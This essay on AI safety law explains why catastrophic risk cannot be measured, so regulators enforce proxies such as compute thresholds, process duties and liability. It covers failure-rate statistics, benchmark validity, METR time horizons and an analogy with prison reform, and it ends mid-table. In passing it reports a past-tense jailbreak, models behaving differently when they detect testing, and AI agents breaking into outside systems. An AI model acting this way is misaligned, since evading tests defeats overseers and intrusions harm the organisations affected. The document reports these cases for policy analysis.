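# Choosing enforceable proxies when AI safety outcomes cannot be measured

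## What does it mean to enforce a proxy instead of an outcome?

Most safety laws aim for an outcome goal, which is a state of the world such as few road deaths, meat that is safe to eat or breathable air in factories. Officials can seldom enforce that state directly, so they instead enforce a proxy, which is something they can observe, such as a vehicle's speed, a temperature log or a form that a company must file by a deadline.

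Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on proxies more than most laws do. Legislators want to prevent the most capable AI systems from causing catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a system helped someone build. No inspector can examine a system, or the company that trained it, and determine beforehand whether the system will cause a catastrophe. The laws therefore require companies to report certain facts, follow certain procedures, or pay if harm occurs instead.

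### The speed limit

The standard illustration is the speed limit, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used in 1991. Its purpose is safe driving. A legislature could enact the rule "drive safely" and leave the police and the courts to apply it, but it enacts a limit of 55 miles per hour instead. That limit is a poor measure of safety. An alert driver on a dry, empty road may be perfectly safe at 65, while someone doing 50 in thick fog obeys the limit and endangers everyone nearby. In Schauer's vocabulary, which has become standard, the speed limit, like most proxies, is both over-inclusive, because it prohibits some harmless conduct, and under-inclusive, because it permits some harmful conduct.

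A legislator may still prefer a numerical speed limit. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article that applies Schauer's ideas to AI law, argues that people find a number much easier to follow and to enforce consistently, and that in many cases this benefit outweighs the errors. A driver can check her speedometer to know whether she is complying, whereas under "drive safely" she has to guess what an officer will think. The officer needs a radar gun and very little judgement, and two officers will reach the same answer. The limit also lets the police act before anyone crashes. So the legislator is comparing the mistakes built into the number with the mistakes that drivers, police and judges would make if they had to apply the purpose themselves.

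Whether a proxy is good depends on the rule's purpose, which its wording may not reveal. *The governance misspecification problem* illustrates this with H.L.A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a public park. If the rule exists to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If it exists to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can play loud music without a vehicle. The article calls a legal rule misspecified when its proxy fails its purpose. One of the AI proxies it examines is the compute threshold, which is set at a certain amount of computation used to train a model. A compute threshold has the same structure as the speed limit. Some models above it will be harmless and some below it may not be, but anyone with the training records can tell which side a model is on.

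### Three substitutes for the outcome

A compliance rule, like a speed limit, is a duty that a company can be shown to have met or broken from its conduct alone. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can check whether it received the notice.

A process duty requires a company to have and follow a procedure for managing risk, whatever the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compared British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services with the EU's AI Act, and found that all of them rest mainly on the same cycle inside the firm: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then improve the safeguards and correct what went wrong. For frontier developers,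 the companies that train the most capable general models, this duty usually takes the form of a safety framework, a published document that states how the company will assess and limit severe risks. A developer could follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model, or ignore it for a year without harming anyone.

A backward-looking penalty is a sanction or an award of damages for what has already happened. Suppose an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, breaks into a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer. The court can observe an outcome, which an inspector reading a safety framework cannot, but it does so only after the harm is done and in a single case. A penalty helps prevent a catastrophe only if the prospect of it changes the developer's behaviour years beforehand, so prevention again depends on something other than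 the outcome.

### Where regulation can intervene

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's activity. Prescriptive regulation, which the paper calls "technology-based", intervenes at the acting stage and specifies equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage. It sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation, the academic name for a process duty, intervenes at the planning stage and requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write its own rules for controlling them.

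Compliance rules can belong to more than one type, since a fixed limit can apply to equipment, conduct or emissions. Disclosure rules are also hard to classify, because Coglianese and Lazer classify them by the legislature's purpose. If the legislature wants to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, but if it wants managers to notice a risk and change course, the rule is an elementary form of management-based regulation. Many AI transparency duties could be classified either way.

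Liability for harm is not one of the three types, because it sets no requirements in advance for a firm's equipment, results or plans. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash explain that liability assumes the firm is a "black box" that calculates its response to the risk of a later penalty. Management-based regulation drops that assumption and targets what happens inside the firm.

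According to Coglianese and Lazer, performance-based rules are workable when the government can cheaply measure a firm's effects on society. Prescriptive rules are workable when the firms in a sector are similar and their technology is stable, because a single good solution will fit them all. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, since firms know far more about their own hazards than the government does.

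They count a well-correlated proxy as a measurement, and give the example of a power plant, whose carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated from the fuel it burns. Training compute is not so closely related to harm. It correlates loosely with a model's general capability, and a capable model does not necessarily cause a catastrophe. An AI law that uses a compute threshold is therefore not performance-based regulation through a proxy, as a fuel-based carbon limit would be. The threshold mostly determines which companies the law's other duties apply to.

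Advanced AI meets neither condition in the scheme. Its most important effects are hard to measure, and the technology changes too quickly for a list of required equipment to stay sensible for long. But the case for process duties here rests partly on ruling out the alternatives, and Coglianese and Lazer caution that the benefits are only potential. Firms will probably not implement anything costly unless the regulator can ensure that they include the public's goals in their planning and then carry out the plans.

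Meat inspection is one example of this approach. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant charts its production line, lists what could go wrong at every stage, and identifies the points at which it can control each hazard. It then sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, keeps records and corrects any breach. The plant does not need the department to approve its plan beforehand, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take samples of the meat. Sampling matters for the comparison with AI because it gives the food regulator a direct, if partial, view of the result, in addition to the duty it imposes on the process.

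Process duties also vary in how much they demand. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, requires firms to write a plan for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require firms to follow the plan. Similarly, a rule for AI developers could require them only to publish a safety framework, or also to follow it.

A small experiment on AI in government illustrates how widely practice can vary under the same process duty. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, under eight reasonable configurations of the model. Accuracy against human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to all eight configurations,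 under which a person would review any answer with an extracted confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. A public body using any of these configurations could truthfully report that it had a procedure for human review. The task was mundane and the scores were not calibrated probabilities, so the figures do not carry over to catastrophic risk. They do illustrate Yorke's more general claim that having a governance requirement does not establish that the checks work.

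### What an agency can see

Coglianese writes that to judge whether a regulator is succeeding, an evaluator can measure the regulator's own activity, such as rules issued and inspections made; the behaviour of firms, including whether they comply; or the underlying problem that led to the regulation. He thinks measures of the underlying problem are almost always the best indicators. In AI safety, an evaluator can count activity and behaviour, such as how many developers published a framework and how many filed reports on time. But the underlying problem is the probability of a catastrophe, which no agency has a way to measure.

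Some safety regulators can measure outcomes more easily than AI regulators can. Workplace injuries, for example, are common enough to show a trend. *Adopting Results-Based Measurement for Improved Organisational Performance and Accountability*, by Adams, Ratcliff and Macky, describes how New Zealand's workplace safety service, which had previously counted outputs, set out to measure its contribution to making people safer and healthier at work.

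*Performance Measures for the Criminal Justice System* (DiIulio, Alpert and colleagues, 1993) takes up a related distinction, drawn by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, between operational and nonoperational goals. A goal is operational if one can compare it unambiguously with the actual state of affairs. "Putting an American on Mars by the year 2010" is operational, and "keeping America first in space technology" is not. "No catastrophic harm from AI" is nonoperational as a standard for judging a company today. Although a catastrophe would be obvious if it happened, the company's present state offers nothing definite to compare with the goal.

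Wilson also sorted government agencies into four types, based on whether managers can observe the work their staff do (outputs) and whether they can observe what that work achieves (outcomes). Coglianese and Lazer use "output" for a firm's effect on society, which is closer to Wilson's "outcome".

| | Results observable | Results hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Work observable** | Production: an office that pays pensions | Procedural: an army in peacetime |
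| **Work hard to observe** | Craft: detectives, who work out of sight but solve the case or fail to | Coping: police officers on patrol |

An AI safety regulator is most naturally a procedural agency, because its managers can count the frameworks their staff reviewed and the companies they questioned, but cannot see how much danger this removed. It may drift towards being a coping agency, because much of the valuable work would be expert judgement of whether a developer's tests were any good, and a manager cannot easily tell a shrewd review from a credulous one.

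Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, made the first systematic attempt to measure Wilson's typology. They coded more than 20,000 stated objectives of US federal agencies from 2000 to 2012, and counted an objective as observable only if its attainment could be credited directly to the agency's own programmes. That definition is stricter than requiring only that the outcome be visible, and it suits AI better, because even when everyone can see that a year has passed without an AI catastrophe, nobody can see whether the regulator contributed to that.

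Agencies in this position count what they do instead. In his essay for DiIulio and colleagues, Wilson observed that proxies for police performance "almost always turn out to be process measures", such as response times and arrest rates, which may or may not bear any relation to crime or public order. He thought the search for better city-wide statistics was hopeless, and advised choosing something smaller and closer to what citizens want. For example, police could compare the state of one neighbourhood before and after an intervention, with a resident hired to count the drug dealers and sleeping vagrants on the street at set intervals. That count is still a proxy for public safety, but a much closer one than the arrest rate.

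### When a penalty looks back, and what a duty is about

People often describe rules as preventive and penalties as retrospective, and the description runs together two questions that have independent answers.

One question is whether a penalty is backward-looking, meaning based on something that has happened, or forward-looking, meaning based on a prediction. A fine for speeding is backward-looking, while suspending the licence of a driver whose eyesight is failing is forward-looking because it is based on a prediction about how he will drive. The purpose of the penalty doesn't affect this classification. A court may fine a speeder because he deserves it or to deter others, but in both cases the fine is for a past act.

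The other question is whether the duty concerns a result (do not injure anyone) or conduct (do not exceed 55 mph). A speeding fine is backward-looking and concerns conduct, so the driver owes it even if the road was empty. Damages under strict liability, where the injured party need not prove fault, are backward-looking and concern a result. A fine on an AI developer for missing a reporting deadline is the same kind of penalty as a speeding fine. If a regulator orders the same developer to withhold a model until it completes further tests, the order is forward-looking and does not depend on anyone having broken a rule.

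Negligence, the ordinary basis for damages, depends on both result and conduct, since a case requires an injury but is decided on the defendant's conduct. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for the failures of human agents and machines depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions were taken, and they expect autonomous AI to strain that test because its actions are hard to foresee. Even when the harm is clear, a judge must decide whether the developer took enough care by asking what it tested, what it knew and which procedures it followed. An inspector enforcing a process duty would have asked the same questions before the release.

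The distinction affects what a reformer should ask for. Someone who complains that AI law only punishes after the fact may mean that no official can stop a release, or that developers owe no duties until somebody is hurt. A power to forbid releases would answer the first complaint. The second calls for duties about conduct, which a legislature can enforce entirely through fines for past breaches.

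## Why can the safety of advanced AI not be measured as an outcome?

No agency can measure the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, so none can set a maximum and test systems against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, is the closest thing to an official account of the problem. It notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Several obstacles prevent such measurement, and more testing would remove only some of them.

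### Rare failures take very many trials to rule out

Suppose a system fails on a fixed fraction *p* of its tasks, and a tester runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The largest failure rate not ruled out therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with an exact bound, and this formula is its zero-failure case.

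For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

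Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a loose standard for a popular product. A service that answers a million requests a day could meet it and still fail 100 times daily. Aviation, which people most often hold up as the model of quantified safety, has a far stricter standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours for critical functions such as flight control. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. For onboard software, the industry relies instead on a process duty under the DO-178 standard, which requires developers to document and trace every stage of the work.

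A computer can run 30,000 prompts and easily score the answers if the right answers are clear-cut, so the number of trials is not always the main difficulty for AI. The rule of three also requires trials that represent real use, which is much harder to arrange.

### A general-purpose system has no representative trial

People use a general-purpose system for whatever occurs to them. Bengio and colleagues think this variety makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way the system could fail. They give the example of researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Testing 30,000 harmful prompts in the present tense would have given a valid bound on the failure rate for such prompts, but not for past-tense ones.

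The assumption fails completely under deliberate misuse, because an attacker tries different wordings until one works instead of drawing requests at random. He can then reuse that wording and share it with others. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 randomly chosen wordings may fail nearly every time for someone who has found one that works.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the lack of a theory for generalizing from test results to untested cases. When a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, a regulator can infer that it will do so at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration. Drug regulators similarly choose trial patients by characteristics, such as body weight, that pharmacology links to a drug's effect. Deep-learning models have no such theory, because their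 training can exploit any correlation in the data. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a talking toy for children with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and then explain bomb-making to a child who asks without using it.

They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), however large, indicates a model's future behaviour. This seems too strong, because a random sample of a system's real traffic would support an estimate for that traffic, just as a pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing why people vote as they do. But their argument does hold for tests written in advance, which are what a regulator has before release. It also holds for extrapolating from this year's users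 to next year's, who may have connected the same model to new tools.

deVadoss gives a result about the part that testing misses. If an audit does not reach some region that makes up a share *ρ* of real use, the cost of the resulting wrong decision can be as high as *ρ*/2 or more, however precisely the auditor has measured everything else. That figure counts each failure as one unit of harm. Where the untested region contains the catastrophic uses, a small *ρ* is little comfort.

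### There is no base rate for a catastrophe that has not happened

Insurers and engineers usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in the past. For catastrophes caused by advanced AI the count is zero, but a short run of zeros establishes little. If each of the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 counts as one trial without a catastrophe, the formula for clean trials gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the annual probability. Even this weak bound depends on treating the models of 2023 and 2026 as the same system.

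In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties more than risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or impact of the bad outcome. On this view, a regulator who sorts AI systems into "high risk" and "low risk" is presenting a judgement as a measurement.

When engineers have no record of a type of accident, they can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this method, probabilistic risk assessment, among those that researchers have adapted to advanced AI. It works when each step has its own record, as the failure of a valve or pump does. For an attack with an AI-designed weapon, the steps would include whether the model gives useful help and whether the attacker can obtain the materials, and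 Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to assess how much material barriers still constrain such attackers. Less severe events, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, may eventually help researchers estimate some of the probabilities, but nobody knows how many such events to expect for each catastrophe.

### A test may not measure what its name promises

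Even a large and representative test helps only if it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this construct validity. A personality questionnaire has it if the score is good evidence about personality, which nobody can observe directly. The safety of a language model also can't be observed directly, so any benchmark meant to test it raises the question of whether its score is good evidence about safety.

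Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the field attends to this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword, which left 2,189, and then used a language model to exclude irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded how its creators defined the property they wanted to measure, where they got the tasks, how they scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the results.

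About 78% of the papers defined the property. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, and Bean and colleagues single out benchmarks for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend), which often target ideas such as "harmlessness" that people define differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The creators took all their test items from readily accessible data in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The last figure matters for the rule of three because readers may take the failure rate to be zero when a paper reports no failures and no error bound.

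These percentages cover only what the papers reported, so a benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't defend it. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on average on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may include some that matter most when a developer decides whether to release a model.

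A model can become less reliable while its benchmark scores barely change. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models can also distinguish some tests from ordinary use and behave differently in them.

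A benchmark's validity can be partly measured. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two criteria from the social sciences. Scores on different benchmarks for the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others. A regulator could apply these criteria to benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and discard any that measure something else, such as general knowledge. These criteria would not show whether the remaining scores predict catastrophes, because that would require comparing the scores with a record of catastrophes.

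### Tests run out at the top

Some developers argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do anything catastrophic. This argument works only while the model fails tests for the relevant capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

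METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached the upper limit of its own tests in 2026. For its best-known measure, the time horizon, staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, let a model attempt all the tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon is hard to estimate. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and quoted METR as calling results in that range "unstable". METR added that the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. On its results page, *Task-Completion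 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite of the time.

METR (2026) had already explained in March that the results depended more on choices in the analysis as models completed more of the suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

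A ceiling of this kind can be raised. In November METR published an update with new evaluations, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. People have to mark tasks like that, so the tests that still challenge the best models can't be run 30,000 times.

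A time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research work. If he is right, models are less capable at that work than the benchmarks suggest, which is reassuring. But the most closely watched measure of AI capability would still not transfer reliably to actual work, and a regulator could not be sure that the next error would also be an overestimate.

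The rate of AI progress can be estimated more reliably than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could also affect the doubling time. The uncertainty about the level is a problem for law, because a rule that applies once a model reaches a certain capability depends on measuring that level.

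### A quiet year does not show that a rule worked

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a regulator has made AI safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI safety law cuts the annual probability of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% if it works. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99% if the law works and 98% if it is useless, so observing one barely helps to distinguish the two. It would take about 295 such years in a row for the evidence to reach 20 to 1 in the law's favour, assuming AI itself stayed the same throughout.

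Comparing places or companies does not help with catastrophes, because there are none to count on either side. Such comparisons do help with speed limits, for example when one state raises its limit and its neighbour does not. Too much else also varies, including the safeguards that companies would have adopted anyway and the skill of potential attackers. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are sparse. They call the resulting choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma".

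Counting smaller incidents would give a regulator more data, but the count would need careful interpretation. A falling count may mean safer systems, less use of them, or less reporting. deVadoss also points out that a measure based only on a system's failures will always favour switching the system off and giving its work to people, whatever the consequences.

### The case that safety can be certified

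Levy and Perl dispute that AI law has to do without measured outcomes, and think regulators have simply never specified one. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it applies, a decision they compare with setting a speed limit. The developer would then have to use a statistical tool to show that the system's probability of failure stays within that limit.

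The tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input, such as adding noise to a photograph, and records the model's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer. If those confidence scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed into one, RoMA calculates how often such a change would cause an error. An extension averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings. The estimates were within 1% of the true answer on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for researchers to calculate that answer exactly.

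Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with the camera system of an automatic emergency brake, as a proof of concept rather than a certificate for a real car. The example suits the method because the failure is clear (the system misses a pedestrian) and engineers can list the disturbances it will meet, such as glare or a scratched lens. Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion and propose to bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard but conservative formula. For a margin that small at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images, which is impractical even in this favorable case. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2.3 million images, which is feasible.

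deVadoss's scheme is designed for AI systems at work in a particular job. He would certify a deployment, meaning a specific model with its instructions, tools and human fallback, and the certificate would expire. In his standard example the auditor certifies that a system fails less than 5% of the time if it fails no more than 11 of 400 trials. The firm must declare what mixture of cases the system will face, and pays a penalty if real traffic turns out differently. The auditor selects cases from that traffic at random and keeps the selection secret until afterwards, so that the system cannot treat them specially.

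He also deals with firms that retest until they pass. Each test carries some chance of certifying a bad system by luck, and deVadoss treats that chance as an error budget that the firm has to spread over all its tests. He simulated 24 successive certifications in which the unacceptable versions sat exactly at the failure threshold:

| How the budget works | Runs with at least one false certificate | Acceptable versions certified |
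|---|---|---|
| A fresh 5% allowance for every test | 23% | 94% |
| An allowance that halves each time | 1% | 21% |
| An allowance that firms earn back with each certificate | 34% | 92% |

The earn-back scheme limits the proportion of certificates that are wrong. That may be the right aim for systems that sort insurance claims, but it is a poor fit for a danger where one wrong certificate could be enough to cause the harm. All of these figures come from simulations, and deVadoss did not test any real AI system.

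Both proposals are persuasive for narrow systems, and a legislature could reasonably require something like them for a braking system or an automated benefits decision. A frontier model does not meet their conditions. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA's statistical assumption often fails for language models when the input contains typing errors, that a certificate covers only the chosen range of inputs, and that general-purpose models remain an open problem. RoMA also excludes deliberate attacks by design. Aviation's limit came out of decades of expert deliberation, and AI has no accident record that a regulator could use to set one.

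deVadoss's method requires somebody to decide, soon after each sampled case, whether the system failed. With a catastrophe the harm might come months later, through a user whose questions looked harmless. The dangerous cases would also be very scarce in the sample. In his example an auditor needs 312 cases from a subgroup to certify it separately. If the subgroup is 1% of traffic, a random audit has to cover 31,200 cases to find that many. If dangerous requests were one in a million, it would have to cover 312 million, and would then have shown only that the system fails on fewer than 5% of them.

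### What can be measured

Regulators are still left with a good deal that they can observe before any catastrophe:

- Training compute, and whether a company has met its reporting and process duties.
- The failure rate of one fixed version of a system on a defined set of cases, with an error bound. It lapses when the developer changes the model or people start using it for something else.
- How often known methods of attack get past a model's safeguards. Unknown methods stay outside the figure.
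- Performance on tasks with checkable answers, and the speed at which it is improving, which is the more reliable of the two.
- Whether several tests that claim to measure the same ability agree with one another.
- Incidents and near misses (events that could have led to severe harm but did not), provided that someone has a duty to report them and the regulator knows how much use the systems are getting.
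- The presence of a dangerous capability. If a model completes a dangerous task under test conditions, the tester has shown that it can. If it fails, the tester may have asked in the wrong way, and Bengio and colleagues caution that a search that finds no risks does not show that the risks are low.

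## What did prisons and sentencing do when rehabilitation could not be shown to work?

For most of the twentieth century, American prisons aimed to make prisoners less likely to commit crimes than when they arrived. In the 1970s, many researchers and politicians concluded that nobody could show prisons were achieving this. Congress and the states then rewrote sentencing law to base sentences on what an offender had already done, and some scholars proposed judging prisons only on how well they confined people. This is a useful precedent for AI law because later research tested the belief that helped to justify the change.

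### A goal judged by reoffending

Cullen, in *Correctional Rehabilitation*, traces the goal of rehabilitation to a congress of prison administrators and reformers in Cincinnati in 1870. Its main recommendation was the indeterminate sentence, which kept a prisoner in prison until he had reformed, however serious or trivial his crime. The reformers compared sentencing to medicine. One shoplifter may steal because she is desperate for money and another because her friends dared her, so they reasoned that giving both the same sentence made no more sense than giving two patients the same drug. In the early twentieth century, states acted on this idea by setting up parole boards to decide when a prisoner was safe to release and using probation officers to report on each offender's life before sentencing.

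A parole board based its decision on a prediction of what the prisoner would do, but no test could show that a particular prisoner was cured. The system assumed that staff knew what caused a person's crimes and how to treat it, and that they would use their wide discretion for treatment rather than to keep order or please politicians. Cullen considers both assumptions demanding.

Researchers could count how many released prisoners offended again, a measure called recidivism. Klingele (2019), in *Measuring Change*, objects that it records only whether a person reoffended. A drug dealer who gives up dealing but shoplifts canned food counts as a failure, just like a man who beats his wife again. A programme that made people's crimes rarer and less serious could therefore look ineffective. Klingele would also record the time between offences and whether later offences are less serious.

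### "Nothing works"

The most famous review of this evidence is Martinson's *What works?* (1974), published in the magazine *The Public Interest*. With Douglas Lipton and Judith Wilks, Martinson had assessed 231 evaluations of programmes for offenders, ranging from individual counselling to training in life skills. He concluded that, with few exceptions, these programmes had had "no appreciable effect on recidivism". In his last heading, he asked whether nothing worked, and journalists and officials concluded that nothing did.

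Cullen points out that Martinson's argument was subtler than the slogan. Martinson sorted the programmes into 11 categories and could not find a consistent effect in any of them. Counselling might reduce reoffending in one study and make no difference in the next, so he could not tell a policymaker that a counselling programme would work. Many individual programmes could still have succeeded. In 1975 the researcher Ted Palmer re-examined the same studies and found that 48% reported positive results.

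The article soon reached the White House. Ryan's memorandum *Prison Reform* (1975) summarised it for one of President Ford's aides after a Justice Department official had mentioned the study in a meeting about the State of the Union address. The American Prospect's *Getting Prisons Straight* (1990) called it arguably the most influential article *The Public Interest* had ever published, and compared it with the Coleman Report, which had reached similarly discouraging conclusions about schools. Education researchers responded to Coleman by studying what the more effective schools did differently, but according to the magazine, prison research had no comparable follow-up.

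In 1979 Martinson withdrew his claim that all rehabilitation programmes were "impotent". After analysing 555 studies, he wrote in a law review that some programmes did reduce reoffending appreciably, and the article's subtitle urged caution about sentencing reform. He died that August. According to Cullen, people kept citing the 1974 article as established truth and ignored the correction.

### The turn to desert

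The main alternative to rehabilitation was desert, the principle that an offender should receive the punishment he deserves for what he did. Its best-known statement was Andrew von Hirsch's *Doing Justice* (1976), the report of the private Committee for the Study of Incarceration. Von Hirsch argued that a sentence should be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, meaning the harm done and the offender's blame for it, with some allowance for previous convictions. He thought judges should not add time because an offender seemed likely to reoffend or needed treatment. He also wanted punishments to be mild by American standards, with a five-year maximum for almost every crime short of murder.

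The case for sentencing people according to what they deserved did not depend on Martinson being right. Under the rehabilitative ideal, two people could commit the same theft and one could spend years longer in prison because a board doubted his progress. Many people thought that unjust even if the treatment worked. *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, an article on responsibility in law and medicine, describes the general difficulty that if only good consequences justify punishment, it is hard to explain why punishing someone excessively, or punishing an innocent person, would be wrong whenever society as a whole gained from it.

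In federal law, the change came with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The Act created the US Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines in the form of a grid. The grid sets the seriousness of the offence against the offender's criminal history, and each cell gives a sentencing range in months. The Act abolished parole for new federal crimes, so that prisoners would serve most of the sentence a judge announced. It also instructed the Commission that imprisonment is not an appropriate way to rehabilitate anyone. In *Tapia v. United States* (2011), a judge had apparently lengthened a woman's sentence so that she could complete a drug treatment programme. The Supreme Court held that the Act forbids this.

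The Act still required judges to consider deterrence and the protection of the public alongside desert, and an offender's criminal history helps to predict future crimes as well as to measure blame. But the Act replaced a parole board's judgement that a prisoner had reformed, which no court could verify, with a guideline range that an appeal court can recalculate from the record of the case.

### Logan's case for judging prisons by confinement

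Sentencing law sets how long someone stays in prison, but not how to tell a good prison from a bad one. In a 1993 essay for the volume by DiIulio and colleagues, the sociologist Charles Logan gave the fullest answer based on the principle that offenders should get the punishment they deserve.

Logan argues that if people have rights, others have a duty not to violate them, and that a duty is empty without a sanction. Punishment is therefore a necessary response to a violation of rights, whether or not it does any good later. In his view, justice is backward-looking, because it treats people according to what they have done and never as a means to somebody else's safety. Justice is also a property of the process, so a punishment is just or unjust while officials are carrying it out, and nobody has to wait for its results to judge it.

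He then considers what a prison can fairly answer for. Rehabilitation, deterrence and incapacitation (preventing crimes by keeping offenders locked up) all have their effects mainly outside the walls, where families, employers and the police have more influence than a warden does. A prison judged on these effects is likely to look like a failure however well its staff work. Logan wanted a mission that was narrow, specific to prisons, achievable and measurable mostly inside them, and made up of activities with value in themselves. His answer was that a prison should keep its prisoners, and do so fairly, efficiently and "without undue suffering". He called this the confinement model, and he derived eight dimensions of performance from it:

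| Dimension | What the prison must do | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep prisoners in, and contraband out | Escapes, drug tests |
| Safety | Protect prisoners and staff | Assaults, injuries |
| Order | Enforce the rules | Disturbances, discipline reports |
| Care | Keep prisoners healthy | Suicide attempts, medical visits |
| Activity | Keep prisoners busy | Hours of work, enrolment in classes |
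| Justice | Treat prisoners fairly | Days between a charge and its hearing, grievances |
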